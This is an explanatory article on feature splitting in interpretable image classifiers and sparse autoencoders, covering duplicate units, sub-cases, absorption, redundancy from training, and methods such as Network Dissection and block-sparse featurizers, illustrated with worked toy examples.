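# Feature splitting in interpretable image classifiers: why one concept can occupy several units, and how to detect it

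## What does it mean for a feature to split?

An interpretable image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into classes and shows the basis for each decision in a form a person can check. In many such models, the basis is a short list of units, each of which should detect one visual pattern, such as a white head or a hooked bill. The model might assign a photograph to the class Western Gull because five units responded strongly to it. This explanation is less reliable when units and patterns don't match one to one, which happens often. Several units may respond to the same pattern, or one unit may respond to unrelated patterns. Researchers use "feature splitting" in connection with both problems, so readers have to work out which one is meant each time.

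### From photograph to class score

The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) is a convenient example because a reader can do its last step by hand. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues built it in *QPM* (2025) to classify bird species, car models and everyday objects.

A photograph of a gull, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, first passes through the backbone, a deep network (often ResNet-50, a standard design) that turns the pixels into a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid over the picture with one number per cell, and the number is high wherever the backbone detects that map's pattern. A map for white heads would have high numbers around the gull's head and numbers near zero over the sea. The model then averages each map into a single number, so a map of four cells with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 becomes 1. The average reflects how strongly the pattern appeared but not where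 it appeared.

A *unit* is one channel of the layer just before the classifier's last layer, meaning one map and its average. Papers on these models often call it a "feature" or "neuron". ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, of which a typical QPM keeps 50 for CUB-2011, a benchmark of 200 bird species.

The last layer, or *head*, turns the unit activations into one score per class (a *logit*), and the class with the highest score wins. In an ordinary ResNet-50 each class puts its own weight on all 2,048 units, some positive and some negative. The QPM head is a table of zeros and ones, with the same small number of ones, typically five, in every class's row. If $S_c$ is the set of units assigned to class $c$, and $f_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, the score is simply

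$$y_c = \sum_{j \in S_c} f_j .$$

The score for Western Gull is the sum of five numbers. Each of the 200 classes uses five of the 50 units, so the average unit is used for 20 species and has to detect something they have in common. This arrangement also makes classes easy to compare. In one example from Norrenbrock and colleagues, the lists of units for Rottweiler and Doberman differ only at the dog's head, so the model tells the two breeds apart by the head alone.

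The same researchers report similar results with backbones other than ResNet-50, and *DINO-QPM* (2026) puts the same kind of head on a visual foundation model, a large image network pretrained for general use.

### Concepts, and units that detect several

People usually say that a unit should detect a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that one can identify across different instances. For an image classifier, a *concept* is a visual pattern that the model treats as one thing, whether or not people have a word for it. A yellow bill with a red spot would qualify, and so would a plumage texture that no birdwatcher has named.

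Human words can mislead us about whether a unit represents one concept or several. In *MonoQPM*, a follow-up to QPM, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give the example of a unit that responds to black and to brown. A language-based labelling method would call it a detector of "dark", but the network may process black and brown separately and merely store both in the same unit. They therefore ask whether the model predicts better once black and brown have a unit each.

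A unit exhibits *polysemanticity* when it responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that changing the unit's activation must also change the model's behaviour with respect to each concept. To get clear cases, *MonoQPM* merges the 200 bird classes of CUB-2011 with 196 classes of cars and trains a QPM on the mixture, called CUBCars. The paper assumes that birds and cars share no concept except colour. The units are generally not specific to birds or to cars, and one illustrated unit responds to both. Such a unit works like a logical OR. A high value means that a bird pattern or a car pattern is present, but it is impossible to tell which from the value alone.

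People disagree about whether two patterns count as "unrelated". InceptionV1, an older image network, has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that it detects a single shape common to the two. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, conclude that polysemanticity is relative to the human vocabulary: a unit looks polysemantic when none of our concepts covers everything it responds to. That seems right for labels that people assign from outside. But if a concept is whatever the model treats as one thing, the model's internal activations are also evidence. If earlier layers respond to the cats and the cars in clearly different ways, the model has two concepts, even if the shapes look alike to us. Norrenbrock and colleagues found this kind of separation in the internal activations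 for the bird-and-car unit.

*Superposition* is a different arrangement, in which a network encodes concepts as overlapping directions across many units, so no single unit carries a concept. Suppose a layer has four units and each concept raises a different pair of them. A red crest raises units 1 and 2, a wing bar raises 1 and 3, and a headlight raises 3 and 4. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can encode six concepts. A head with negative weights can still detect each concept if only one is present at a time. For example, adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting units 3 and 4 gives a positive score for the red crest and zero or less for the other five concepts.

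Every unit in that toy layer belongs to three pairs, so every unit is polysemantic. Superposition makes units polysemantic, but units can also be polysemantic without it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic units can arise even though the network has enough units for all its concepts. QPM seems to be another such case. *MonoQPM* argues that QPM's sparse head of zeros and ones rules out superposition among the final units, but still finds polysemantic units among them.

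Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from work with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, serves as a unit and should ideally fire for only one concept. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) presents the method as a remedy for polysemantic units in image networks, where latents have captured textures and object parts.

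### Two meanings of "feature splitting"

Researchers encounter feature splitting when they enlarge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as one latent being replaced by several more selective ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example from language models, where a latent for punctuation marks may split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

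*MonoQPM* uses the same term for a deliberate operation. It takes a finished QPM and replaces each unit that detects several concepts with several units that detect one concept each.

Both uses describe a change from one to many, which is presumably why they share a term, but they differ in whether the "one" was a single concept to begin with. Barez and colleagues mention a latent that fires on the word "bank" in both financial and geographical texts, and that a larger dictionary splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". Sparse-autoencoder researchers would call this feature splitting, as they would the case of commas and periods. But "bank" was two concepts sharing a latent, so separating them is an improvement, whereas the punctuation case divides a single concept.

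From here on, *feature splitting* means the representation of one concept by several units. *Dividing a unit* means deliberately replacing a polysemantic unit with several single-concept units, even where the original papers call it splitting.

### Duplicates, sub-cases and continua

Feature splitting takes different forms, and a method that finds one can easily miss another.

Duplicates are units that respond to the same concept on the same images. Dictionaries of sparse autoencoders contain them, and Barez and colleagues report that they tend to activate together. Classifiers can acquire them too. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues warn that if the model keeps very similar units, several of them develop towards the same concept during the last phase of training. Activating together suggests that units are duplicates but doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues use the term "feature family"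 for latents that tend to activate together, and members of a family may stand for different aspects of a concept or for neighbouring concepts. For example, a unit for white heads and a unit for webbed feet may activate on the same photographs because gulls have both.

Sub-cases behave the opposite way. Each unit takes a share of the concept's images and stays silent on the rest, as with the commas and the periods. Zhang and colleagues define this form with sets. Let $\theta$ be the set of inputs on which a broad unit fires, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ the sets for the narrower ones. The broad unit has split when

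$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l .$$

In words, the narrower units together cover what the broad one covered, and they hardly overlap. The definition was stated for a small and a large sparse autoencoder, but it needs only sets of inputs, so it also applies to the units of a classifier. A classifier trained once may never have had the broad unit, so the set of images that show the concept has to stand in for $\theta$. Someone must decide which images those are and that they show one concept rather than two. For a split reported in the language model GPT-2 small, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study establishing that the resulting latents play distinct roles in the model. Without a test of their roles, it remains unclear whether the latents are fragments of one concept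 or separate concepts.

In image models, a concept can also split within a single picture. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision model that processes a picture as a grid of small patches. Neighbouring patches of the same region often activated different latents, and a single latent's activation map had holes inside the object it should have covered. If two units of a classifier divided a lawn between them in this way, their maps would hardly overlap, but both would have high values after averaging over the picture. The classifier's head would receive only those averages, so the activation maps would be needed to distinguish the two units from duplicates.

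When a concept varies continuously, several units can each cover part of its range. For example, as a gull's head turns from left profile through front view to right profile, a different unit might respond to each of the three poses. Neighbouring units overlap on the poses in between, while the two profile units never fire together. These units don't fit the set definition, which requires pieces that do not overlap, and they are not duplicates either. Research on this form of splitting is recent and mostly about sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues mention it only briefly, citing work by Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026) on latents that together cover a smooth range of variation.

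### Reading a split off the numbers

The following activations are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. Count a unit as firing when its value exceeds 0.5.

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. White-headed gull, perched | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2. White-headed gull in flight, seen from above | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 3. Crow in flight, seen from above | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
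| 4. Crow in flight, seen from below | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 5. White-headed gull in flight, seen from below | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 6. Car, seen from the front | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Units A and B are duplicates. Both fire on images 1, 2 and 5, the ones showing white heads, and their values never differ by more than 0.1. The correlation between the two columns is above 0.99.

Units C and D hold sub-cases of "spread wings". C fires on images 2 and 3, which show the bird from above, and D fires on images 4 and 5, which show it from below. They never fire on the same image, and together they cover all four flying birds. Their correlation is about −0.66, so a search for similar columns would miss them. Only the image descriptions show that C and D belong together.

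Unit D is also polysemantic, because it fires on the car. Together, C and D fire on images 2 to 6, which are the four pictures of spread wings plus the car, so the set definition holds only after the car is removed. Real units can easily combine splitting and polysemanticity in this way, and then one has to separate the concepts a unit responds to before one can recognise its part in a split.

Suppose the class "gull" adds up the scores of units A, B and D. Image 5 gets 2.5. Image 2 shows the same kind of bird with its wings just as wide open, but it gets only 1.5 because the class uses the unit for one half of the wing concept and not the other. Someone reading the explanation may well count three pieces of evidence, although there are only two concepts and both A and B represent the white head. If this person switches off unit A to test how much the class depends on the white head, the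 score of the perched gull drops from 1.7 to 0.8 and not to zero. The experiment would understate how much the white head matters because B still carries the concept.

The car scores 1.0 as a gull, and 0.9 of that comes from unit D. This is called *interference*, which is score wrongly added to a class because a shared unit fired for another concept. Interference can persist through training partly because it doesn't always change the winning class.

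Duplicates take up a large share of an explanation that has only five places per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose five with the limits of human attention in mind, and if three of the five units detect the same concept, the explanation has room for only three concepts. Mencattini and colleagues point out that a fragmented latent, which nominally detects a concept but fails to fire on parts of it, is hard to trust. Someone who assumes the concept is absent whenever the latent doesn't fire will sometimes be wrong. Polysemantic units make an explanation misleading because it leaves out some of the concepts they detect. In the *MonoQPM* experiment with birds and cars, Norrenbrock and colleagues divided the five units behind the class Western Gull and found that all five were polysemantic. The five units stood for more than five concepts, several of which the divided model no longer assigns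 to the gull.

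## Why does ordinary training give one concept several units?

Most image classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the correct class gets a much higher score than the others. The loss depends only on the class scores, so splitting one concept across several units does not increase it as long as the scores stay the same.

Suppose a network has one unit for white heads, with activation $f$, and the classification head gives it a weight of 1.2 for the class Western Gull. If four identical units replace it, each with a weight of 0.3, they still contribute $4 \times 0.3f = 1.2f$ to the gull's score, so every prediction stays the same. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, which is enough for many copies unless training also limits how many units the classification head may use.

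Ordinary training permits copies, and one likely reason it produces them is that copies with slightly different errors are more useful than a single unit.

### Averaging out the noise

Suppose a white-head unit should output 1 when the bird has a white head and 0 when it doesn't, but each unit adds a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.4$. The classifier head averages $k$ such units and labels the bird white-headed if the average exceeds 0.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$.

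| Copies | Noise in the average | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 16 | 0.1 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

Four times as many copies halve the noise. On a real test set, the error rate would usually fall more slowly than in the table, because some pictures lie very close to the boundary between two classes and noise doesn't cause every mistake.

The errors do need to be independent. If any two copies have errors with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

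$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, sixteen copies reduce the noise from 0.4 to only about 0.29, and no number of copies would get it below 0.28. Exact copies have $\rho = 1$ and don't reduce the noise at all.

### Clones in wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found a pattern that fits this arithmetic. They trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST) and to sort small photographs into the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 or the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The networks they examined had 512, 512 and 1,024 units, respectively, in the last hidden layer. They kept a random "chunk" of that layer's units, set the rest to zero, and measured the test error without retraining, repeating this for 500 random chunks of each size.

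The error fell quickly as small chunks grew. Beyond a critical size, a chunk could classify almost all the training images correctly by itself, and its test error was about the same as a complete network of the same width. The critical size was about 50 units for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. As chunks grew past this size, their test error approached that of an ensemble of 20 networks. The remaining gap shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the number of units in the chunk, which is the rate at which averaging reduces independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call chunks above the critical size "clones". The CIFAR-10 layer has 512 units, enough for five clones that share no units.

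The rate alone is fairly weak evidence for averaging. Doimo and colleagues mention that earlier work found a different rate, $1/w$, in networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on the squares of the weights). Their second test, which used linear regression to predict every activation in the layer from the activations in one chunk, is more persuasive. Above the critical size, the prediction was almost perfect, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated from unit to unit. The extra units therefore provided additional noisy readings of information already in the chunk.

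Clones appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay and training continued until it made no errors on the training images. A family of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.2 million photographs, showed no clones. Even the widest, with 8,192 units in its last layer, misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its units weren't enough to reconstruct the rest. This matters here because QPM usually starts from a ResNet-50. Bird datasets such as CUB-2011 are far smaller than ImageNet, so a network might fit one completely and develop clones, but Doimo and colleagues didn't test that.

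A clone is a group of 50 or more units, and two clones share the information in the whole group, so their individual units need not match. Suppose one group has a unit for white heads, with activation $a$, and a unit for yellow bills, with activation $b$. Another group has units with activations $a+b$ and $a+2b$. Either group's activations can be calculated from the other's, but neither unit in the second group is a copy of a unit in the first, and both units in the second are polysemantic.

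### Prunable and redundant units

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) asked in *Frivolous Units* what happens to individual units as networks get wider. They distinguished *prunable* units, whose removal has little effect on the network's output, from *redundant* units, whose activations are a linear combination of the activations of other units in the layer. They varied the width of several networks from a quarter to four times the standard size, using CIFAR-10, ImageNet and synthetic data.

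To measure prunability, they switched off units at random and checked how many test images kept their predicted label. The score was the share of units they could switch off before 20% of the labels changed. To measure redundancy, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a layer's activations. If 30 directions account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 100 units, the other 70 units count as redundant.

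In most of the experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. The number of remaining units also grew, but more slowly, so the wider layers did not just duplicate units. Changing only the variance of the initial random weights shifted the balance between prunable and redundant units.

Pruning a redundant unit can still change the class score, as a construction by Casper and colleagues shows. If two identical units have activation 0.9 and weights of 5.5 and −4.5, together they add $4.95 - 4.05 = 0.9$ to the class score, the same as one unit with a weight of 1. But removing the second unit raises the contribution to 4.95. If both units detect a white head, someone reading the weights would also see one as strong evidence for the gull and the other as strong evidence against it.

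These results seem to conflict with those on clones. Casper and colleagues found redundant units in ImageNet networks, and weight decay only modestly changed the trends in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Both findings are probably right, because the tests differ. Principal component analysis ignores the last 5% of the variance, and Casper and colleagues averaged the result over all layers. A clone has to do everything the last layer does, including classifying the training images.

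Units can be redundant in this sense without feature splitting. If a unit for dark plumage equals the sum of a unit for black and a unit for brown, the analysis counts one of the three as redundant, although no two of them are duplicates. Casper and colleagues also found that networks trained on random labels became more redundant with width, so redundancy can arise even when the labels are unrelated to the pictures.

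### Redundancy as error correction

Engineers add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply the same idea to neural networks. Their source of noise is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction $D$ of a layer's units. If a layer can carry an amount of information $C$ and uses all of it, with no redundancy, then after $N$ layers with dropout only

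$$C(1-D)^N$$

survives. A redundant code can repair the damage at each layer and carry about $C(1-D)$ all the way through. With $D = 0.2$ and five layers, that's 80% of $C$ instead of 33%.

They estimated redundancy from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which give the variance along each independent direction. If the eigenvalues fall off steeply, the network uses only a few of its available directions. In an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, they found more redundancy in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. This pattern may not hold in classifiers, which have a different task. Higher dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall off faster, but dropout can't be the only cause of redundancy, since Doimo and colleagues found clones without it.

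Copying also uses more units than necessary to protect information. Protecting two concepts against the loss of any one unit by copying takes four units, with activations $a$, $a$, $b$ and $b$. Three units with activations $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ are enough, because any two of them determine both $a$ and $b$, but the third unit then detects two concepts. Marshall and Kirchner similarly expect noise to spread a representation over many units in a way that discourages single-concept units. Protection against noise is a good reason for redundancy, but it could produce polysemanticity as easily as feature splitting.

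Some redundancy may have other causes. *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) studied idealised models of biological neurons and found their codes far from optimal at correcting errors. It concluded that error correction couldn't fully explain the codes' redundancy.

### Counting units per concept

To learn whether several units detect the same human-readable concept, researchers have to label the units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this with a collection of images in which people had marked examples of 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. For each unit, the method selects the image regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the regions marked for each concept. The score for a concept is the area where the two sets of regions overlap, divided by the total area they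 cover. A unit is labelled as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, used the method to count object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two AlexNets (an early design from 2012) and two much deeper ResNets. One network of each design was trained to recognise objects from ImageNet and the other to recognise scenes from the Places dataset. The last column of the table is the first count divided by the second.

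| Network and training data | Object detectors | Distinct labels | Detectors per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

The last column is best read as units per label, not units per concept. The ImageNet ResNet has eleven units per label, but one label can cover several concepts. The most common label in the networks trained on ImageNet was "dog", and ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog. A unit for spaniel ears and a unit for bulldog faces could both get the label "dog" even though the network treats them as different concepts. The label set also merges positional variants such as "left" and "top". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, reports that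 detectors with the same label vary in appearance within a single network.

Widening a layer gives a similarly ambiguous result. When Bau and colleagues increased AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, they found more detectors and more distinct concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. The extra units may have been duplicates or may have responded to unlabeled patterns.

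Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that accuracy depends little on having units that match words. They replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures of those units, which preserved all the information but eliminated 80% of the distinct concepts. After retraining the later layers, they got an accuracy of 51.7% with the mixed units and 51.9% with the original ones. Labeling a unit also doesn't establish its role in the decision. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection to Network Dissection, which doesn't test whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

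Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how many units it takes to detect a concept. For each concept, they learned a weighted combination of the units in an AlexNet layer, kept the units with the largest weights, and learned new weights for those. In the last convolutional layer, performance at recognising whether a picture contained the concept levelled off at about 50 units for most categories and about 15 for scenes. Performance at outlining the concept in the picture peaked at 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

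There are several possible reasons why sixteen units outline a dog better than one. The units could be noisy duplicates, or each could cover only some dogs, and both would be feature splitting. Or one unit could detect muzzles and another paws, in which case several concepts combine to make a dog. Fong and Vedaldi have some evidence for the last possibility. In the recognition task, the weights for "dog" were most similar to those for "muzzle" and "paw". They also found that the best single unit for a concept often missed it completely in individual pictures. This fits well with each unit covering only some examples of a concept, though a noisy detector would miss some pictures too.

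All of these counts come from networks that are now old. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies Network Dissection to concept detectors learned from EfficientNet and Inception-v3, and again counts labelled detectors and unique labels separately. Both networks are newer than AlexNet, but neither is a recent design, and several concepts can still share a word. *QPM*'s warning about similar units is more direct evidence of duplicates.

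## Why do sparse autoencoders cut one concept into many latents?

Ordinary training allows several units to represent one concept because this doesn't change the class scores. Training a sparse autoencoder often favors feature splitting, which in this section means that several latents represent one concept, because splitting a concept lowers the loss. A large dictionary therefore tends to contain many fragments of concepts.

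### The loss

Let $x$ be the vector of activations that a layer produces for an image, or for one position in it. The encoder turns $x$ into latent activations, and the decoder uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or positive. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one latent. If latent $j$ has activation $f_j$, it adds $f_j$ times its direction to the reconstruction. Training minimises

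$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j| .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents off, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input.

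Both versions treat each input separately. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the root cause of the problem, because nothing in the loss requires a concept to activate the same latent from one input to the next.

### When splitting pays

Suppose a latent for spread wings fires with activation 1 on 100 images, half showing the bird from above and half from below. Two latents with the same direction could replace it, one firing on the views from above and the other on the views from below. Each image would still have one active latent with activation 1, so the reconstructions and their error would stay the same. The L1 penalty would still add up to 100, so this split doesn't change the loss.

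Splitting a concept lowers the loss when each new latent fits its own images better. Suppose the activation vectors have length 1, and the views from above and the views from below lie on opposite sides of the shared direction, each 20 degrees away from it. A single latent along the shared direction reconstructs them best with an activation of $\cos 20° = 0.94$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2 20° = 0.117$. Two latents, each pointing at its own sub-case, leave no error, and each image still activates only one latent. The activation rises from 0.94 to 1, which adds about $0.06\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty, so the total saving is about $0.117 - 0.06\lambda$ per image. That is positive for any $\lambda$ below about 1.9, a very heavy penalty for vectors of this length. Under TopK, the only drawback of the split is that it takes up one more place in the dictionary.

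Although a dictionary has a limited number of latents, using a spare one to split a common concept can reduce the loss more than using it to detect a new, rare one. If spread wings appear on 10% of images, splitting them saves about $0.1 \times 0.117 = 0.0117$ per image on average. If a leg ring appears on 1% of images with the same strength and has no latent of its own, giving it one saves at most 0.01. Jin and colleagues likewise criticize large dictionaries for using capacity on variations of concepts they already have.

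Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. In one dictionary, the concept "starts with L" had one latent for lower-case l and another for upper-case L. They counted a split when an extra latent improved a probe for the letter, and found more splits in dictionaries with fewer active latents per input. They didn't consider this kind of split a serious problem, because both latents were easy to find and understand.

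### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific concept implies a general one, as a hooked bill implies a bill.

Let $w_1$ be the direction for "bill" and $w_2$ the direction for "hooked", both of length 1 and at right angles. An ordinary bill produces $x = w_1$ and a hooked bill produces $x = w_1 + w_2$. Ideally, the dictionary has a separate latent for each direction. A hooked bill then gives both latents an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

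A merged latent with the direction $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the hooked bill alone. Its activation is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about 1.41. This works if the "bill" latent stays off for hooked bills, and the encoder can arrange that by using the weights $w_1 - w_2$ for it:

$$(w_1 - w_2)\cdot w_1 = 1, \qquad (w_1 - w_2)\cdot(w_1 + w_2) = 0 .$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct every image perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty and fewer active latents. Its "bill" latent now detects bills that aren't hooked.

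Training can reach this arrangement gradually. If the specific latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the general direction, the penalty on a hooked bill becomes

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2} ,$$

which is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Every small step lowers the loss. Jin and colleagues derive the penalty in this form. In the original proof by Chanin and colleagues, the merged direction may grow longer than 1, so the penalty falls all the way from 2 to 1.

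*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the proof compares only dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs anything. But Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in autoencoders they trained on artificial data. They built vectors from four perpendicular concepts and gave the autoencoder four latents, with $\lambda = 0.00003$. When the concepts appeared independently, each latent matched one concept. When one concept appeared only alongside a more common one, the latent for the common concept stopped firing where both were present. If the strength of the common concept varied a little, absorption was often partial. For example, its latent fired at 0.22 where the concept had a strength of 1.

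In Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a component for "starts with S". Switching that latent off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. Once the "starts with S" component was removed from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model did represent the first letter of "short", and the first latent's failure to activate came from the autoencoder's dictionary.

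Someone who looks only at the strongest examples for the S latent would see words starting with S and have no reason to suspect that it misses some. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates for first letters of up to about 0.35, increasing with the width and sparsity of the dictionary. The rates depend on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand and come from a single spelling task, so they are a poor guide to how common absorption is elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues expect their measure to miss cases because it ignores partial absorption and absorption by several latents together.

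### Curves at every angle

The curve is the best-studied example of a concept that varies continuously. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves within a narrow range of orientations, and together they cover most orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. She then measured how the latents responded to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that had no corresponding neuron. If the concept is "curve", with orientation as a property that varies, the autoencoder has split that concept into more pieces than the neurons had, rather than discovering missing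 concepts.

A circle shows why the number of pieces has no natural limit. Suppose each orientation is a point on a circle of radius 1, and each image activates only one of $N$ evenly spaced latents. The squared error is largest for an orientation halfway between two latents, where it equals $\sin^2(180°/N)$.

| Latents | Spacing | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45° | 0.146 | 0.050 |
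| 16 | 22.5° | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 36 | 10° | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, but never to zero. A larger dictionary can always lower the loss by dividing the circle more finely, though at some point using the latents elsewhere lowers it more.

The sparsity penalty favors representing a circle of orientations with 36 latents rather than four. Because the circle lies in a plane, four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, are enough to reconstruct every orientation exactly. But most orientations would then need two active latents, and the L1 penalty would reach 1.41 halfway between the axes. With 36 latents, a single one can closely approximate any orientation at a penalty of about 1.

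*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument more generally and proposes a different kind of dictionary, the *block-sparse featurizer*. It groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks are active, but the directions within an active block can take any value, positive or negative. The length of a block's activation vector indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the vector's position within the block indicates which version of the concept it is.

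They trained such a dictionary on InceptionV1 with 16 directions per block. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation and reconstructed the whole range as a connected loop. The loop was more complicated than a circle. As the curve turns through 360 degrees, a component that completes one cycle accounts for about 59% of the loop's variance, one that completes two cycles for 18%, and one that completes three for 12%. The two-cycle component has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which would explain why some InceptionV1 neurons respond to both.

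To check that the faster components weren't an artefact of the method, Fel and colleagues fed the same block an artificial input containing only the simple circle and noise. Each of the two faster components then had about 0.04% of the variance. The faster components also make tiling less accurate, because the loop bends away from each latent's direction more quickly. If each component traces a circle, the published variance shares up to the fourth component imply worst-case errors three to four times those in the table.

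In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post about the work, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the neurons and the sparse-autoencoder latents as fragmented views of one continuous structure. The paper goes further and calls the many curve latents an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. I would accept that for the number of latents, which depends on the dictionary. The fragmentation itself is less clearly an artefact, because InceptionV1's own neurons also divide the range of orientations, and they were trained without a sparse autoencoder. The experiment shows that the activations form a continuum, but not that later layers use orientation as a single quantity.

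### Evidence from image models

There are few direct measurements of splitting and absorption in vision models, and all the absorption rates above come from language models. Gorton presents her results as examples and doesn't try to establish how common they are.

Her examples include both kinds of change from one to many. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side, and the autoencoder seems to divide it into a general boundary latent and a latent for boundaries with fur. Absorption could occur in such a pair, but the paper doesn't test whether the general latent stays inactive on fur.

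Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with one latent for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger L1 penalty. In these, the mixed latent became weaker and the other two stronger. The penalty helped separate two patterns that shared a neuron, which is closer to dividing a unit than to feature splitting.

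Fel and colleagues provide more quantitative evidence from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, not a classifier. For each ImageNet class, they looked for the single latent or block that detected it best. Blocks detected classes better than latents at every sparsity level they tried, and had smoother activation maps. This is what one would expect if individual latents cover only parts of a concept, and the smoother maps are consistent with the holes that Mencattini and colleagues found in latent maps for DINOv2. However, the comparison doesn't count splits, and the blocks' advantage could also come from having more directions to cover a class.

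Splitting matters more when a classifier uses the latents for its predictions. FaCT, an image classifier from 2025, does this by passing its activations through a sparse autoencoder, so that a class score can be broken down into contributions from latents. If "spread wings" has split into sub-cases, the same evidence appears under a different latent depending on the photograph. Checking that each latent responds consistently to one kind of pattern would not reveal the problem, since a latent for wings seen from above is consistent. Detecting the split requires looking for other latents that belong to the same concept.

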